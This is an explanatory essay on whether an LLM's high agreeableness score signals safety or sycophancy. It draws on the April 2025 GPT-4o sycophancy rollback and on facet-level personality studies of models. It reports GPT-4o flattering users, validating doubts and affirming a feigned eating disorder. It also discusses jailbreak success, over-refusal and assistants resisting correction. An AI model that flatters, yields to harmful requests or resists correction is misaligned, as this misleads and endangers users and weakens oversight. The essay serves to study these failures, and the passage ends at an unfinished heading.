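# Whether high agreeableness in an AI assistant signals safety or sycophancy

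## Agreeableness, sycophancy and harmful compliance defined

Agreeableness is one of the five broad dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. It ranges from hostile, suspicious and callous to kind, trusting and accommodating, and psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, and the models tend to score as agreeable. Such a score is ambiguous evidence about safety. Few people want a hostile assistant, but agreeable people also go along with what others say and want, and an assistant that does the same can cause harm.

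The best-known case dates from April 2025, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, partly to make its default personality feel more intuitive. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. Late on 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's post explaining the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to Bloomberg reporting described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them.

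OpenAI's early explanation concerned reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. In this stage the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The April update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The company launched the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

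The episode shows that a single update can make a model both more accommodating and less safe. It doesn't settle anything about the trait that psychologists measure, because neither post gives a personality score for the update and both use "agreeable" in its everyday sense.

### The trait and its score

The Big Five grew out of the idea that languages develop words for the differences between people that matter most. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected nearly 18,000 English words for traits. Later researchers reduced such lists with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of descriptions that vary together, and repeatedly found five groups. Openness describes how imaginative rather than conventional someone is, conscientiousness how disciplined, extraversion how socially energetic, and neuroticism how prone to worry and low mood. The fifth, agreeableness, is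 an average over narrower traits, or facets. The facets listed in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) include altruism, trust and compliance. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models adapt to individual users, describes agreeable people as considerate, generous, trusting and helpful, and "often willing to compromise their own interests".

The Big Five Inventory, a common 44-statement questionnaire that *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) uses, measures agreeableness by asking respondents to rate statements such as "I am helpful and unselfish" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreeing with other statements, such as "I tend to find fault with others", lowers the score. The scorer subtracts the answers to these reverse-keyed items from 6, so a 1 becomes a 5 and a 2 becomes a 4, and then averages all the agreeableness items.

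Here are four invented answers to real items from a public-domain questionnaire that *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reproduces:

| Statement | Keyed | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| I sympathize with others' feelings. | forward | 5 | 5 |
| I am interested in people. | forward | 4 | 4 |
| I insult people. | reverse | 1 | 5 |
| I feel little concern for others. | reverse | 2 | 4 |

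The four scored answers add up to 18, so they average 4.5, a high score. Averaging the raw answers would have given 3.0, the midpoint. Reverse-keyed items also guard against respondents who agree with whatever they read. Someone who answered 5 to all four statements would score 5, 5, 1 and 1, which averages 3.

### Putting the questionnaire to a language model

The procedure for a model is much the same, except that the researcher can repeat the test at will. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, sent each statement of the Big Five Inventory in a fresh conversation and told the model to rate how well it described the model, replying with a single whole number from 1 to 5. Each model answered each item 30 times, because its output varies from run to run, and the average became its item score. The precaution about yes-saying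 mattered. On extraversion, the 25 models averaged 3.89 on the forward-keyed items and only 3.26 on the reverse-keyed ones, where a consistent respondent would score about the same on both. Lee and colleagues had found that older models declined nearly half the questions on tests of this kind, but no model in the 2026 study refused more than about one in a thousand.

An agreeableness score describes the default assistant, the one ordinary users meet, unless the prompt gives the model a persona, in which case it describes the persona. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) scored only personas. It created 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, described each in 50 to 100 words, and had the model rate how accurately 40 agreeableness statements described each one. The scores therefore apply to those characters, and the default assistant may be quite different.

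Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, tested five models with a 300-item questionnaire that has 60 items for each dimension. They first measured each model's default score, then used trait prompting, in which the model had to answer in keeping with a string of adjectives from one end of the dimension, each preceded by "extremely". They report the resulting shifts as fractions of the scale's four-point range, and the last two columns below show those fractions converted back into scores.

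| Model | Default agreeableness | Told to be highly agreeable | Told to be highly disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.13 | 4.92 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.15 | 4.97 | 1.33 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.03 | 4.78 | 1.47 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 4.03 | 4.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.17 | 4.72 | 1.23 |

Four of the five models in the table score a little above 4 for agreeableness by default. DeepSeek-V3 scores lower, but this may be because it chose answers near the middle of the scale whatever the statement, since its other four trait scores all lie between 2.85 and 3.37. For the four high scorers, the agreeable persona scores less than one point above the default, and the disagreeable persona at least two and a half points below it. An experiment that compares the two personas therefore mostly compares a very hostile character with something close to the ordinary assistant, and it can reveal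 little about going from fairly agreeable to extremely agreeable.

These levels also depend on the questionnaire. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B scored 75 out of 100 for agreeableness on a 50-item test and 88.5 on a 120-item one, a gap that would look like a difference in character if it appeared between two models.

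Newer models have been tested too, but the results show rank and stability more than level. Contreras's sample of 25 models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro were at the low end of agreeableness relative to the other models. Maverick, which scored 4.03 in the table above, could still be the least agreeable of a very agreeable group. Responses to the agreeableness items were also less consistent with one another than those for most other traits, so small differences in rank are unreliable.

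In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, published in November 2026, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4, and found that their Big Five answers were very stable across repeated runs. On Cattell's 16PF, an older personality test, the models averaged only 39 out of 100 for warmth. They also averaged 35 for vigilance, where a low score means a trusting outlook, yet most scored as suspicious on a separate hostility questionnaire. The prompt, in Russian, began by telling the model that it was a human taking a psychological test, and many models said afterwards that they had answered as a hypothetical, well-balanced person. The scores therefore describe something somewhere between the default assistant and a persona. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found that Big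 Five scores failed to predict sycophancy in 11 models.

### Sycophancy and harmful compliance

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, or giving up a correct answer under pressure, at the expense of accuracy or of the users' own interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which covers the GPT-4o episode, describes a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval. For example, a user asks which planet is hottest and the model correctly answers Venus, but when the user objects that it must be Mercury, which is closer to the Sun, the model apologises and agrees. In one of their tests, Fitz and colleagues measure this behaviour by rejecting a model's answers to factual multiple-choice questions and calculating the share of answers it then changes.

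Harmful compliance is carrying out a request that the model should have refused because it would harm someone. For example, a model might write a fake bank text message for a user who wants to get an elderly neighbour's password. Researchers usually measure harmful compliance by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, plain or disguised, that a model answers instead of refusing.

The two failures call for different corrections. The model that abandoned its answer about Venus should have kept it, and refusing to answer would not have helped. The model that wrote the bank message should have declined, even if it got every detail right. So a model can easily have one fault without the other. An assistant that calls every poem brilliant and every business plan a certain success, but refuses every request for help with a poisoning, would get full marks on a test made up of dangerous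 requests. Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI's launch-blocking safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and none of its pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy.

A March 2026 experiment by Lu, Henestrosa and colleagues, *The Company You Keep*, tested behaviour that falls between sycophancy and harmful compliance. Models usually refuse a plain request such as how to manipulate a colleague, so the researchers tested what happens when a user describes having behaved badly and looks for approval. They gave four models 192 such prompts, made from 64 situations at three levels of severity. About 90% of the answers corrected the user and just under 4% reinforced the behaviour. No answers reinforced it at the highest level of severity, but 9% did at the mildest. Qwen3-Next, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, corrected the user in every severe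 case but took the user's side in 23% of the mild ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took the user's side in mild cases, and GPT-5 hardly ever did. The percentages are approximate, because another model categorised the answers and agreed with human annotators on only 83% of a small sample, but the difference between mild and severe cases is too large for such errors to explain. Qwen's good conduct when the harm was obvious was a poor guide to how it would act when the user merely wanted backing.

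Sometimes a single answer is both sycophantic and harmfully compliant. For example, the user who feigned an eating disorder made a request that ChatGPT should have declined, but it responded with flattery.

### Giving way, hostility and the safety direction

In all of these cases the user wants something and the assistant gives way. An assistant could also do harm that nobody asked for, by insulting users, deceiving them for its own ends or quietly sabotaging their work. The human counterpart is the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Lu and colleagues note that these traits share manipulation, selfishness and callousness. Low agreeableness is also part of the profile. A high agreeableness score should therefore be some evidence that an assistant won't do harm out of hostility, because test items such as "I insult people" address such behaviour almost directly. But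 it doesn't rule out harmful compliance. An assistant could truthfully deny that it insults people or gets into arguments, score high on both items, and still write the fake bank message to get the neighbour's password.

Test results do not always distinguish between kinds of harm. The attack success rate, for example, counts a harmful message the same way whether a model playing a callous swindler writes it with relish or a model playing a devoted servant writes it to please.

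A trait's safety direction is how safety changes as the trait's score rises, other things being equal. For agreeableness, the direction is positive if a higher score goes with safer conduct, reversed if it goes with less safe conduct, and ambiguous if the answer depends on the case. A more agreeable model might, for instance, threaten users less but give in to their mistakes more. Other things must be held equal because training can change agreeableness and safety at the same time. Lee and colleagues found, in models that are now old, that alignment tuning, the later training meant to make a model helpful and harmless, raised agreeableness and lowered the Dark Triad traits. Such training commonly also teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, so a comparison of tuned with untuned models would show agreeableness and safety rising together even if agreeableness contributed nothing to safety.

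## What each facet of agreeableness would look like in an assistant

An agreeableness score combines answers about different kinds of conduct. The NEO inventory, a widely used commercial questionnaire, splits the trait into six facets: trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness. Its developers drew on a review of the literature, and *Facet scales for agreeableness and conscientiousness* found support for this structure in a sample of 1,539 adults. The overall score is the sum of the six facet scores (ACER, *NEO PIR IR Sample Report*), so a high score on one facet can offset a low score on another.

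Researchers who test language models often use free substitutes from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of over 3,000 items. *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) shortened the 300-item IPIP version of the NEO to 120 items, four for each facet. The IPIP has its own names for three of the six agreeableness facets. The correlations below, from a community sample of about 480 adults, show how closely Johnson's four-item scales track the originals.

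| NEO facet | IPIP name | Reverse-keyed items, out of four | Correlation with the NEO facet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trust | 1 | 0.73 |
| Straightforwardness | Morality | 4 | 0.54 |
| Altruism | Altruism | 2 | 0.54 |
| Compliance | Cooperation | 4 | 0.62 |
| Modesty | Modesty | 4 | 0.64 |
| Tender-mindedness | Sympathy | 2 | 0.55 |

Seventeen of the 24 items are reverse-keyed, so a model that answered 5 to every statement would average only 2.17 and be rated rather disagreeable. Every item for straightforwardness, compliance and modesty describes a fault, so a model can score high on those facets only by denying the faults.

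Such items may not suit a chatbot well. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Zierahn and colleagues in which the 120-item version scored 0.29 on an index of how suitable its content is for chatbots, where the usual minimum is 0.80. What a facet would mean in an assistant therefore has to be worked out from cases. Suppose one user wants an opinion on her plan to put her savings into a café, and her sales forecast counts every passer-by as a customer. Another user says that he is a landlord whose tenant has asked him to check a leak, and that he needs to open the tenant's door without a key.

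### Trust and straightforwardness

Trust is the belief that other people mean well. Two of the items are "Believe that others have good intentions" and "Trust what people say". Neither extreme is safe in an assistant. A very trusting one would take the café forecast as given and tell the landlord how to open the lock. A very distrustful one would question the forecast, which would help the café owner, but it would also suspect a nurse who asked about overdoses.

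People who design chatbots tend to consider some trust a virtue. Dregger and colleagues define a trusting conversational agent as one that seems free of malice and doesn't assume malice in the user. The opposite tendency is easy to observe in models. Using items written for language models instead of people, Contreras found a factor called guardedness, which covers over-refusal, safety warnings and caution with ambiguous requests. Human observers and an AI judge agreed more about models' behavior on this factor than on the study's other four.

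Straightforwardness means being sincere and not manipulating people. A straightforward assistant would tell the café owner that most passers-by will keep walking. A less straightforward one might call the plan brilliant to keep her coming back. *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* (2026) describes high and low scorers on each facet, and its description of low scorers on straightforwardness includes "Use flattery to get ahead" and misrepresenting facts. Straightforwardness is one of the six facets of agreeableness, so an assistant that admitted to flattering people for gain would lower its own agreeableness score.

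How much protection this gives depends on the questionnaire. Johnson's four items cover using others, cheating, taking advantage and obstructing other people's plans, but not flattery. His inventory includes "Tell the truth", but as a conscientiousness item. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* left out straightforwardness and modesty, and scored its personas only on the four facets it considered relevant to sycophancy. Its agreeableness score therefore lacks the facet most opposed to flattery, which may make agreeableness look more sycophantic than a score based on all six facets would.

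The human flatterer in these descriptions wants something, whereas GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 seems to have come from training that rewarded pleasing answers. A model like that could truthfully deny flattering anyone "to get ahead". Even people's own answers on this facet are hard to confirm. When acquaintances rated 160 people who had taken the IPIP questionnaire, their ratings correlated at only 0.09 with the four-item morality score, compared with 0.35 for sympathy.

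### Altruism, tender-mindedness and modesty

Altruism is concern for other people's welfare, especially when it leads to practical help. Agreeing with "Love to help others" raises the score, and agreeing with "Take no time for others" lowers it. An altruistic assistant would rework the café forecast and warn the owner that she could lose her savings, while an indifferent one would offer a few lines of generic advice. The first item nearly describes an assistant's job, so it probably does little to distinguish between models.

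The landlord is a harder case because helping him might harm his tenant. The altruism items refer only to "others". A person answering them can think of family, colleagues and strangers, but in a chat the user is the only other party present. An assistant could care only about its user and still truthfully say that it loves to help. Altruism protects the tenant only if it extends to people outside the conversation.

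Tender-mindedness, or sympathy, is the facet of compassion. Its items, which include "Sympathize with the homeless" and "Feel sympathy for those who are worse off than myself", are about people in need, who will usually be absent from the conversation. An assistant that acted on these items might think first of the tenant. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* instead describes the facet as prioritising others' feelings. That is much closer to sycophancy, since an assistant that put the café owner's feelings first would soften its verdict on her plan. The facet can therefore look protective or risky, depending on whether one uses the items or the paper's short description.

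Sympathy also raises the question of whether a model feels it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *LMLPA* that ordinary personality items assume emotional experience that language models cannot have. On their view, a model's claims of sympathy indicate at most how it will write.

A sympathetic manner may still affect the user. In an experiment reported in *The Effects of Partner Extraversion and Agreeableness on Trust* (Stavrova, Evans and van Beest, 2022), 258 people decided whether to give £1 to a partner called Cory, who would receive three times the amount and could return some or none of it. Some read that Cory had a soft heart and sympathised with people's feelings, while others read that Cory had little interest in people's problems. The odds of giving the money were 4.7 times as high when Cory was described as sympathetic, although the description gave no information about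 Cory's honesty. If users respond to assistants in the same way, they would be more likely to believe a tender-hearted assistant that was wrong about the café.

Modesty is the absence of self-importance. Agreeing with "Believe that I am better than others" or "Boast about my virtues" lowers the score. A modest assistant would admit that it knows little about the local coffee trade, while an immodest one might promise the café owner that its advice will make her rich. But a modest assistant could also think so little of its own judgement that it dropped a sound objection as soon as she insisted. The items can't show whether a high scorer would do this, because they measure whether respondents feel superior to other people, not how sure they are of a particular forecast.

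### Compliance is not obedience

The NEO facet called compliance describes how a person responds to personal conflict, rather than whether they do what they are told, which is the word's everyday meaning. High scorers defer to the other person, hold back aggression, and forgive, while low scorers would rather fight.

Johnson's version has four reverse-keyed items: "Love a good fight", "Yell at people", "Insult people" and "Get back at others". The shorter scale in *The IPIP-NEO-60*, by Maples, Williamson and colleagues, keeps only "Insult people" and "Get back at others". None of these items mentions an order or a person in charge. The closest item in Johnson's inventory is "Break rules", which is reverse-keyed for conscientiousness.

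An assistant could get full marks for compliance whether it politely refused to help the landlord or told him how to open the lock. In Johnson's large internet samples, the four-item compliance scale was more closely associated with low neuroticism than with agreeableness, which suggests that it measures an even temper at least as much as a willingness to accommodate others.

The name "compliance" can still be read as obedience. Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, studied whether people would continue a tedious visual search when a human or robot coach urged them on. They considered agreeableness perhaps the most relevant trait, partly because psychologists had originally made compliance one of its facets. But they also describe a separate questionnaire, the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale, which does measure going along with requests, particularly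 from people in authority. In the research they cite, scores on that scale rose with neuroticism and fell with extraversion. Agreeable people may prove more obedient in experiments, but the facet's name isn't evidence of that.

Deference in an argument is the part of compliance that should worry a designer. Johnson's four items barely cover it, but fuller descriptions of the facet do. *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* describes high scorers as people who avoid imposing their will on others and low scorers as people who will "contradict others". An assistant that insists Venus is hotter than Mercury after the user has said otherwise would therefore score lower on this part of the facet, even though a sycophancy test would reward its firmness.

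This facet affects responses to harmful requests less directly. When the landlord first asks about the lock, he and the assistant are not in conflict. A conflict arises only if the assistant refuses and he objects, and a strong wish to avoid confrontation could then change the assistant's answer.

### Compassion, politeness and honesty

Agreeableness can also be divided into two parts rather than six facets. Compassion is emotional concern for others, and politeness is a more reasoned respect for what others need and want. *Between Facets and Domains* (DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson, 2007) found these two groups among 15 agreeableness facets, using answers from 481 adults who had completed both the NEO and a second inventory. The two had a correlation of 0.54, so compassionate people are often polite, with many exceptions.

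This division groups honesty with giving way. Straightforwardness and compliance both belong mainly with politeness, and the questionnaire DeYoung and colleagues built for it counts both "Take advantage of others" and "Seek conflict" as signs of low politeness. It seems that people who deal honestly with others also tend to avoid conflict. The two may not go together in a model, which could learn to avoid conflict from one kind of training and to be truthful from another.

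One of the ten items on the politeness scale, "Respect authority", comes close to obedience, but it is among the weakest. In a sample of 480 students, its loading on politeness (how closely the item follows the factor) was 0.33. The loading for "Take advantage of others" was more than twice as strong.

The HEXACO model, which has six dimensions of personality instead of five, separates honesty from agreeableness. Lee and Ashton's *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* describes a dimension called honesty-humility, made up of sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. People low in sincerity flatter others, or pretend to like them, to get favours. HEXACO agreeableness covers forgivingness, gentleness, patience and flexibility, and its opposite is anger. Highly flexible people avoid arguments and accept other people's suggestions "even when these may be unreasonable".

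An assistant high in HEXACO agreeableness but low in honesty-humility could be patient with the café owner and willing to tell her anything, true or not. A HEXACO profile would show these traits as two scores, whereas the NEO would combine them into one. In the HEXACO, altruism belongs to neither dimension and has its own scale, which Lee and Ashton call interstitial.

DeYoung and colleagues doubt that human personality needs the sixth dimension, because straightforwardness and modesty also mark their politeness factor. The dispute matters less for assistants, because patience cannot raise a separate honesty score, whichever side is right about people. Dregger and colleagues also separate honesty from agreeableness in their model for chatbots, so a chatbot could score well on their version of agreeableness without being honest. That version includes flexibility, which experts in an earlier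 study had rated the most relevant facet of agreeableness.

There is also some evidence from models. Contreras found that deference and responsiveness were separate factors when the items came from the behaviour of language models instead of human vocabulary. Responsiveness seems to include much of what earlier studies had recorded as agreeableness and conscientiousness. So being helpful is distinct from giving way, at least in how models describe themselves.

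### Do the parts predict different behaviour?

Some facets of agreeableness may matter more than others in charitable giving. In *Interactions between donor Agreeableness and recipient characteristics in predicting charitable donation*, Yarkoni, Ashar and Wager (2015) showed 284 people in the United States 16 short biographies of people in need. Participants chose how much of a $1 bonus to donate to each person, knowing that one of their choices, picked at random, would count. The researchers expected trust, altruism and tender-mindedness to matter most, and straightforwardness, compliance and modesty to matter less. The results leaned that way, most clearly for altruism and tender-mindedness, but the other facets also had some effect, and the researchers claim only "modest support" for the split.

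A charity task is also likely to favor compassion over compliance. A fair test of compliance would need someone to push the participant to do something, and nobody in this experiment did.

The same study also found that agreeable participants gave more on average, and that the extra generosity went disproportionately to recipients whom most people would consider deserving. This pattern only just reached statistical significance for donations, but it was stronger in ratings of how likeable the recipients were. It suggests that kindness in people can include some judgement about whom to help, which an assistant needs when responding to the landlord's request.

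### Kind and yielding facets

According to UBC Sauder's *NEO Personality Inventory-Revised (NEO PI-R)*, agreeableness can be seen as a combination of friendliness and compliance. For an assistant, it is useful to separate the kind facets, which concern the welfare of others and honest dealing, from the yielding facets, which concern giving way and giving the benefit of the doubt. When a user's wishes conflict with the facts or with somebody's interests, a high score on the kind facets would give the assistant a reason to hold firm, while a high score on the yielding facets would give it a reason to go along.

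This grouping sorts the facets by their consequences for an assistant. Grouping them by the human data would put straightforwardness with compliance. Sorting them this way shows differences that a total score can hide. For example, two assistants could both score 4 out of 5 on altruism, modesty and tender-mindedness. The first scores 5 on trust and compliance and 2 on straightforwardness, while the second scores 3.5 on trust and compliance and 5 on straightforwardness. Both average 4, but only the second seems likely to tell the café owner about her forecast.

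The table gives the loadings on compassion and politeness that DeYoung and colleagues calculated for each facet, the facet's place in the grouping, and the main reason for doubt.

| Facet | Compassion | Politeness | Group | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.65 | 0.64 | Kind | Concern may stop at the user |
| Tender-mindedness | 0.50 | 0.42 | Kind | Sparing a user's feelings can turn into flattery |
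| Straightforwardness | 0.30 | 0.67 | Kind | In people it goes with compliance, and short scales don't ask about flattery |
| Compliance | 0.35 | 0.71 | Yielding | Short scales ask about hostility, hardly at all about deference |
| Trust | 0.42 | 0.42 | Yielding (doubtful) | It divides evenly, and Yarkoni and colleagues class it with compassion |
| Modesty | 0.22 | 0.44 | Unsorted | It could mean admitting limits or abandoning a correct answer |

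## The argument that the safety direction is ambiguous or reversed

Splitting agreeableness into kind and yielding facets leads to a short argument against treating a high score as a sign of safety:

1. In people, agreeableness combines kindness with a readiness to give way.
2. In an assistant, giving way to users shows up as sycophancy and harmful compliance.
3. A total agreeableness score does not reveal which part produced it.

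The weak conclusion is that the safety direction is ambiguous. A high agreeableness score might come from an assistant that looks after people's interests or from one that gives in when challenged, and the score alone can't distinguish them. The strong conclusion is that the direction is reversed, so the more agreeable of two assistants is probably less safe.

The three premises don't establish the strong conclusion, because kindness might do more good than giving way does harm. The conclusion also requires either that giving way matters far more for safety than kindness does, or that the assistants being compared are about equally kind, so that most of the difference in their agreeableness scores comes from how readily they give way.

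### Who has argued for each version

The weak version of this argument often appears as practical advice. Fitz and colleagues recommend that a model's default instructions specify high conscientiousness and openness but only "Medium levels of Agreeableness", which makes sense only if a model can be too agreeable as well as too hostile. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar mix of benefits and trade-offs from adjusting features linked to agreeableness inside a model. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, worry that the warmth people want from AI "may be precisely what makes it sycophantic".

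Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, come closest to the strong version. They used small models that other researchers had trained to fit the sixteen types of the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people partly by whether they decide by thinking or by feeling. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, worked more often on the "feeling" models. Their explanation is that feeling goes with agreeableness in people, so these models tend to give "accommodating responses". But they took that link from the psychological literature and did not measure the models' agreeableness. The English-language "feeling" models also did better on tests of toxicity, privacy and fairness, so the results as a whole fit the weak conclusion better.

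*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* describes agreeableness as a reliable predictor of sycophancy in models that play characters. That makes high agreeableness a sign of less safety, but only with respect to sycophancy. An agreeable character could flatter more and still threaten or deceive less.

### Kindness and giving way in people

If kindness and yielding, the two parts of agreeableness, were correlated in models as they tend to be in people, a model with a high agreeableness score would usually be high in both, and its kindness might make up for its yielding.

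However, compassion and politeness are loosely enough linked to have different effects. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017) gave 340 people the compassion and politeness scales that DeYoung and colleagues had built, and found the same correlation between them, 0.54. The participants also played the dictator game, in which one player divides ten points with a partner who has no say. Politer people gave more (a correlation of 0.20). More compassionate people did too (0.13), but this link nearly disappeared after controlling for politeness.

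In another game, 170 of the participants saw how a dictator might treat someone else and could spend their own points to compensate the recipient. The total they spent correlated more strongly with compassion (0.27) than with politeness (0.11), and only compassion had an effect when the analysis included both. These correlations are small, but this game is closer than the first to the case of the landlord who wants to open his tenant's door, because it involves a third party whom someone else has treated badly. The result suggests that concern for such people comes from the compassionate part of agreeableness.

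Kindness and giving way could separate further in models, because a company can reward one without the other. The frameworks that designers use may still combine them. Dregger and colleagues, for example, include both compassion and flexibility in agreeableness. A chatbot could therefore score higher on their version of the trait by showing more compassion or by giving way more often.

### From giving way to sycophancy

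*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* states the second premise almost outright. It argues that agreeable people's habits of avoiding conflict and compromising on their own positions "map directly onto sycophantic behaviors". That is plausible for deference in an argument, such as the one about Venus.

Studies disagree on whether models behave this way. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* found that more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of 13 small models. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that an agreeable persona raised models' self-report scores but did not change their sycophancy. *The Alignment Floor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agreeable persona added five percentage points of sycophancy in a weaker model and none in Claude Sonnet 4.6. An extraverted persona added 20 points in the weaker model.

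People's impressions of chatbots give the premise some support. Rehani and colleagues had people read a conversation with a chatbot and rate its personality and sycophancy. Ratings of agreeableness and sycophancy correlated at 0.47 in one sample and 0.26 in another. The correlation was more consistent for uncritical agreement (0.48 and 0.32) than for obsequiousness, meaning flattery and eagerness to please (0.29 and 0.04). These readers seem to have seen an agreeable chatbot as one that didn't argue, though not necessarily as one that flattered the user.

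A tendency to give way may also become sycophancy only when combined with other traits. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) use the HEXACO personality model to propose five combinations that could produce it. Each includes a facet of HEXACO agreeableness and at least one trait outside it. One combines flexibility, sentimentality and a lack of curiosity, which together describe someone who adapts to other people's views, is moved by their feelings and doesn't examine what they say. Another combines flexibility, liveliness and low fairness, and produces flattery for personal gain.

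These combinations of traits are hypotheses drawn from research on people, but they suggest the premise is incomplete. A flexible assistant that was also curious might ask the café owner how she had counted her customers, which would reveal the problem with her forecast without a quarrel. It would be more accurate to say that giving way contributes to sycophancy.

The inference from sycophancy to harmful compliance is weaker. *The Alignment Floor* suggests that a model that can't resist false claims "is unlikely to resist harmful requests", but it tested only sycophancy. Qwen3-Next's mixed record in the experiment by Lu and colleagues also suggests that a model can have one fault without the other.

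### Agreeable to whom?

Refusing a request can be kind. If a landlord asks how to open his tenant's lock but has no right to enter, an agreeable assistant has a reason to refuse, because it cares about the tenant.

*Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) reports a similar result from a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter tells participants to give another person electric shocks. The most agreeable personas stopped earlier than those with no assigned personality. The paper suggests that agreeableness served as a proxy for how "good" or "evil" the character was. This counts against the strong conclusion more than the weak one, because the victim is central to Milgram's scenario, whereas the tenant appears only in the landlord's account and an assistant could easily overlook her.

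An assistant deals with the user, the developers who train and oversee it, and outsiders such as the tenant. Being kind to one of them can mean failing another. Dregger and colleagues define a compassionate chatbot as one that conveys empathy and concern for the *user's* well-being. An assistant could fully meet that definition while helping the landlord get into the flat.

Compliance raises the same question. Suppose the developers have told the assistant not to help people open locks that may not be theirs, and the landlord protests when it refuses. The assistant cannot comply with both him and the developers. It could be called "compliant" whichever it obeys, but the two choices have opposite consequences for safety.

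Some deference is also desirable in itself. An assistant that resisted correction, retraining or shutdown by its overseers would be dangerous even if it were pleasant to everyone. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* lists obedience, honesty, cooperation and altruism as separate aspects of an AI system's character, and describes a debate over whether such systems should be "obedient" or "ethical". Obedience to developers is also risky, since they too could ask for something harmful. But an assistant could accept correction without carrying out every order.

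The second premise therefore holds only when an assistant gives way to users, and the common questionnaires don't distinguish users from other parties. Johnson's compliance items, for example, don't specify who the other party is. An assistant that accepted correction from its developers and resisted pressure from its users might give the same answers as one that did the reverse.

The yielding side of agreeableness has benefits in people as well. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* reports that more polite people gave more to others. Compassion had no such effect when real money was at stake. The paper attributes the generosity to respect for others and for social norms. But politeness includes straightforwardness as well as compliance, so it isn't clear how much of the generosity comes from compliance.

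### What a total score can hide

A score that combines different things can still be useful. Embretson and Reise, whom *unidim* quotes, point out that many good test scores are composites. Their examples include the ACT, an American college admissions test that combines English, mathematics, reading and science, and the broad dimensions of the NEO. A college can use the ACT total because strength in any of the four subjects helps a student, even though the total doesn't show who is good at algebra.

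This defence works when the parts all affect the outcome in the same direction. If the argument about assistants is right, kindness makes an assistant safer and giving way to users makes it less safe. Adding the two is then more like adding a driver's skill to the driver's speed. *Thinking twice about sum scores* argues more generally that adding up answers without justification can damage a score's validity and change the conclusions researchers draw from it.

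The remedy is to report the facets separately, which is easy with a 120-item or 300-item questionnaire but impossible with the shortest ones. *The Alignment Floor* and Rehani and colleagues both used a ten-item inventory covering all five dimensions, which leaves too few agreeableness items to separate kindness from giving way.

Here are two invented assistants with the same total. The weights are a crude version of the argument's assumptions. Each kind facet adds to safety, each yielding facet subtracts from it, and modesty has no effect.

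| Facet | Weight | Firm assistant | Pliant assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | +1 | 5 | 4 |
| Tender-mindedness | +1 | 5 | 3 |
| Straightforwardness | +1 | 5 | 3 |
| Modesty | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Compliance | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Trust | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Agreeableness (average)** | | **4** | **4** |
| **Safety (weighted sum)** | | **10** | **0** |

With these weights, safety can range from −7 to 13. An assistant with an average agreeableness of exactly 4 could score anywhere from −1 to 11. One that scored a perfect 5 on every facet would get only 5 for safety, because its yielding facets would also be at their maximum. The safest possible assistant would average between 3.0 and 3.7 for agreeableness, which fits Fitz and colleagues' advice to aim for the middle. That optimum shouldn't be taken literally, because it requires the lowest possible trust, which would make the assistant suspect the nurse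 who asked about overdoses.

### When the direction reverses

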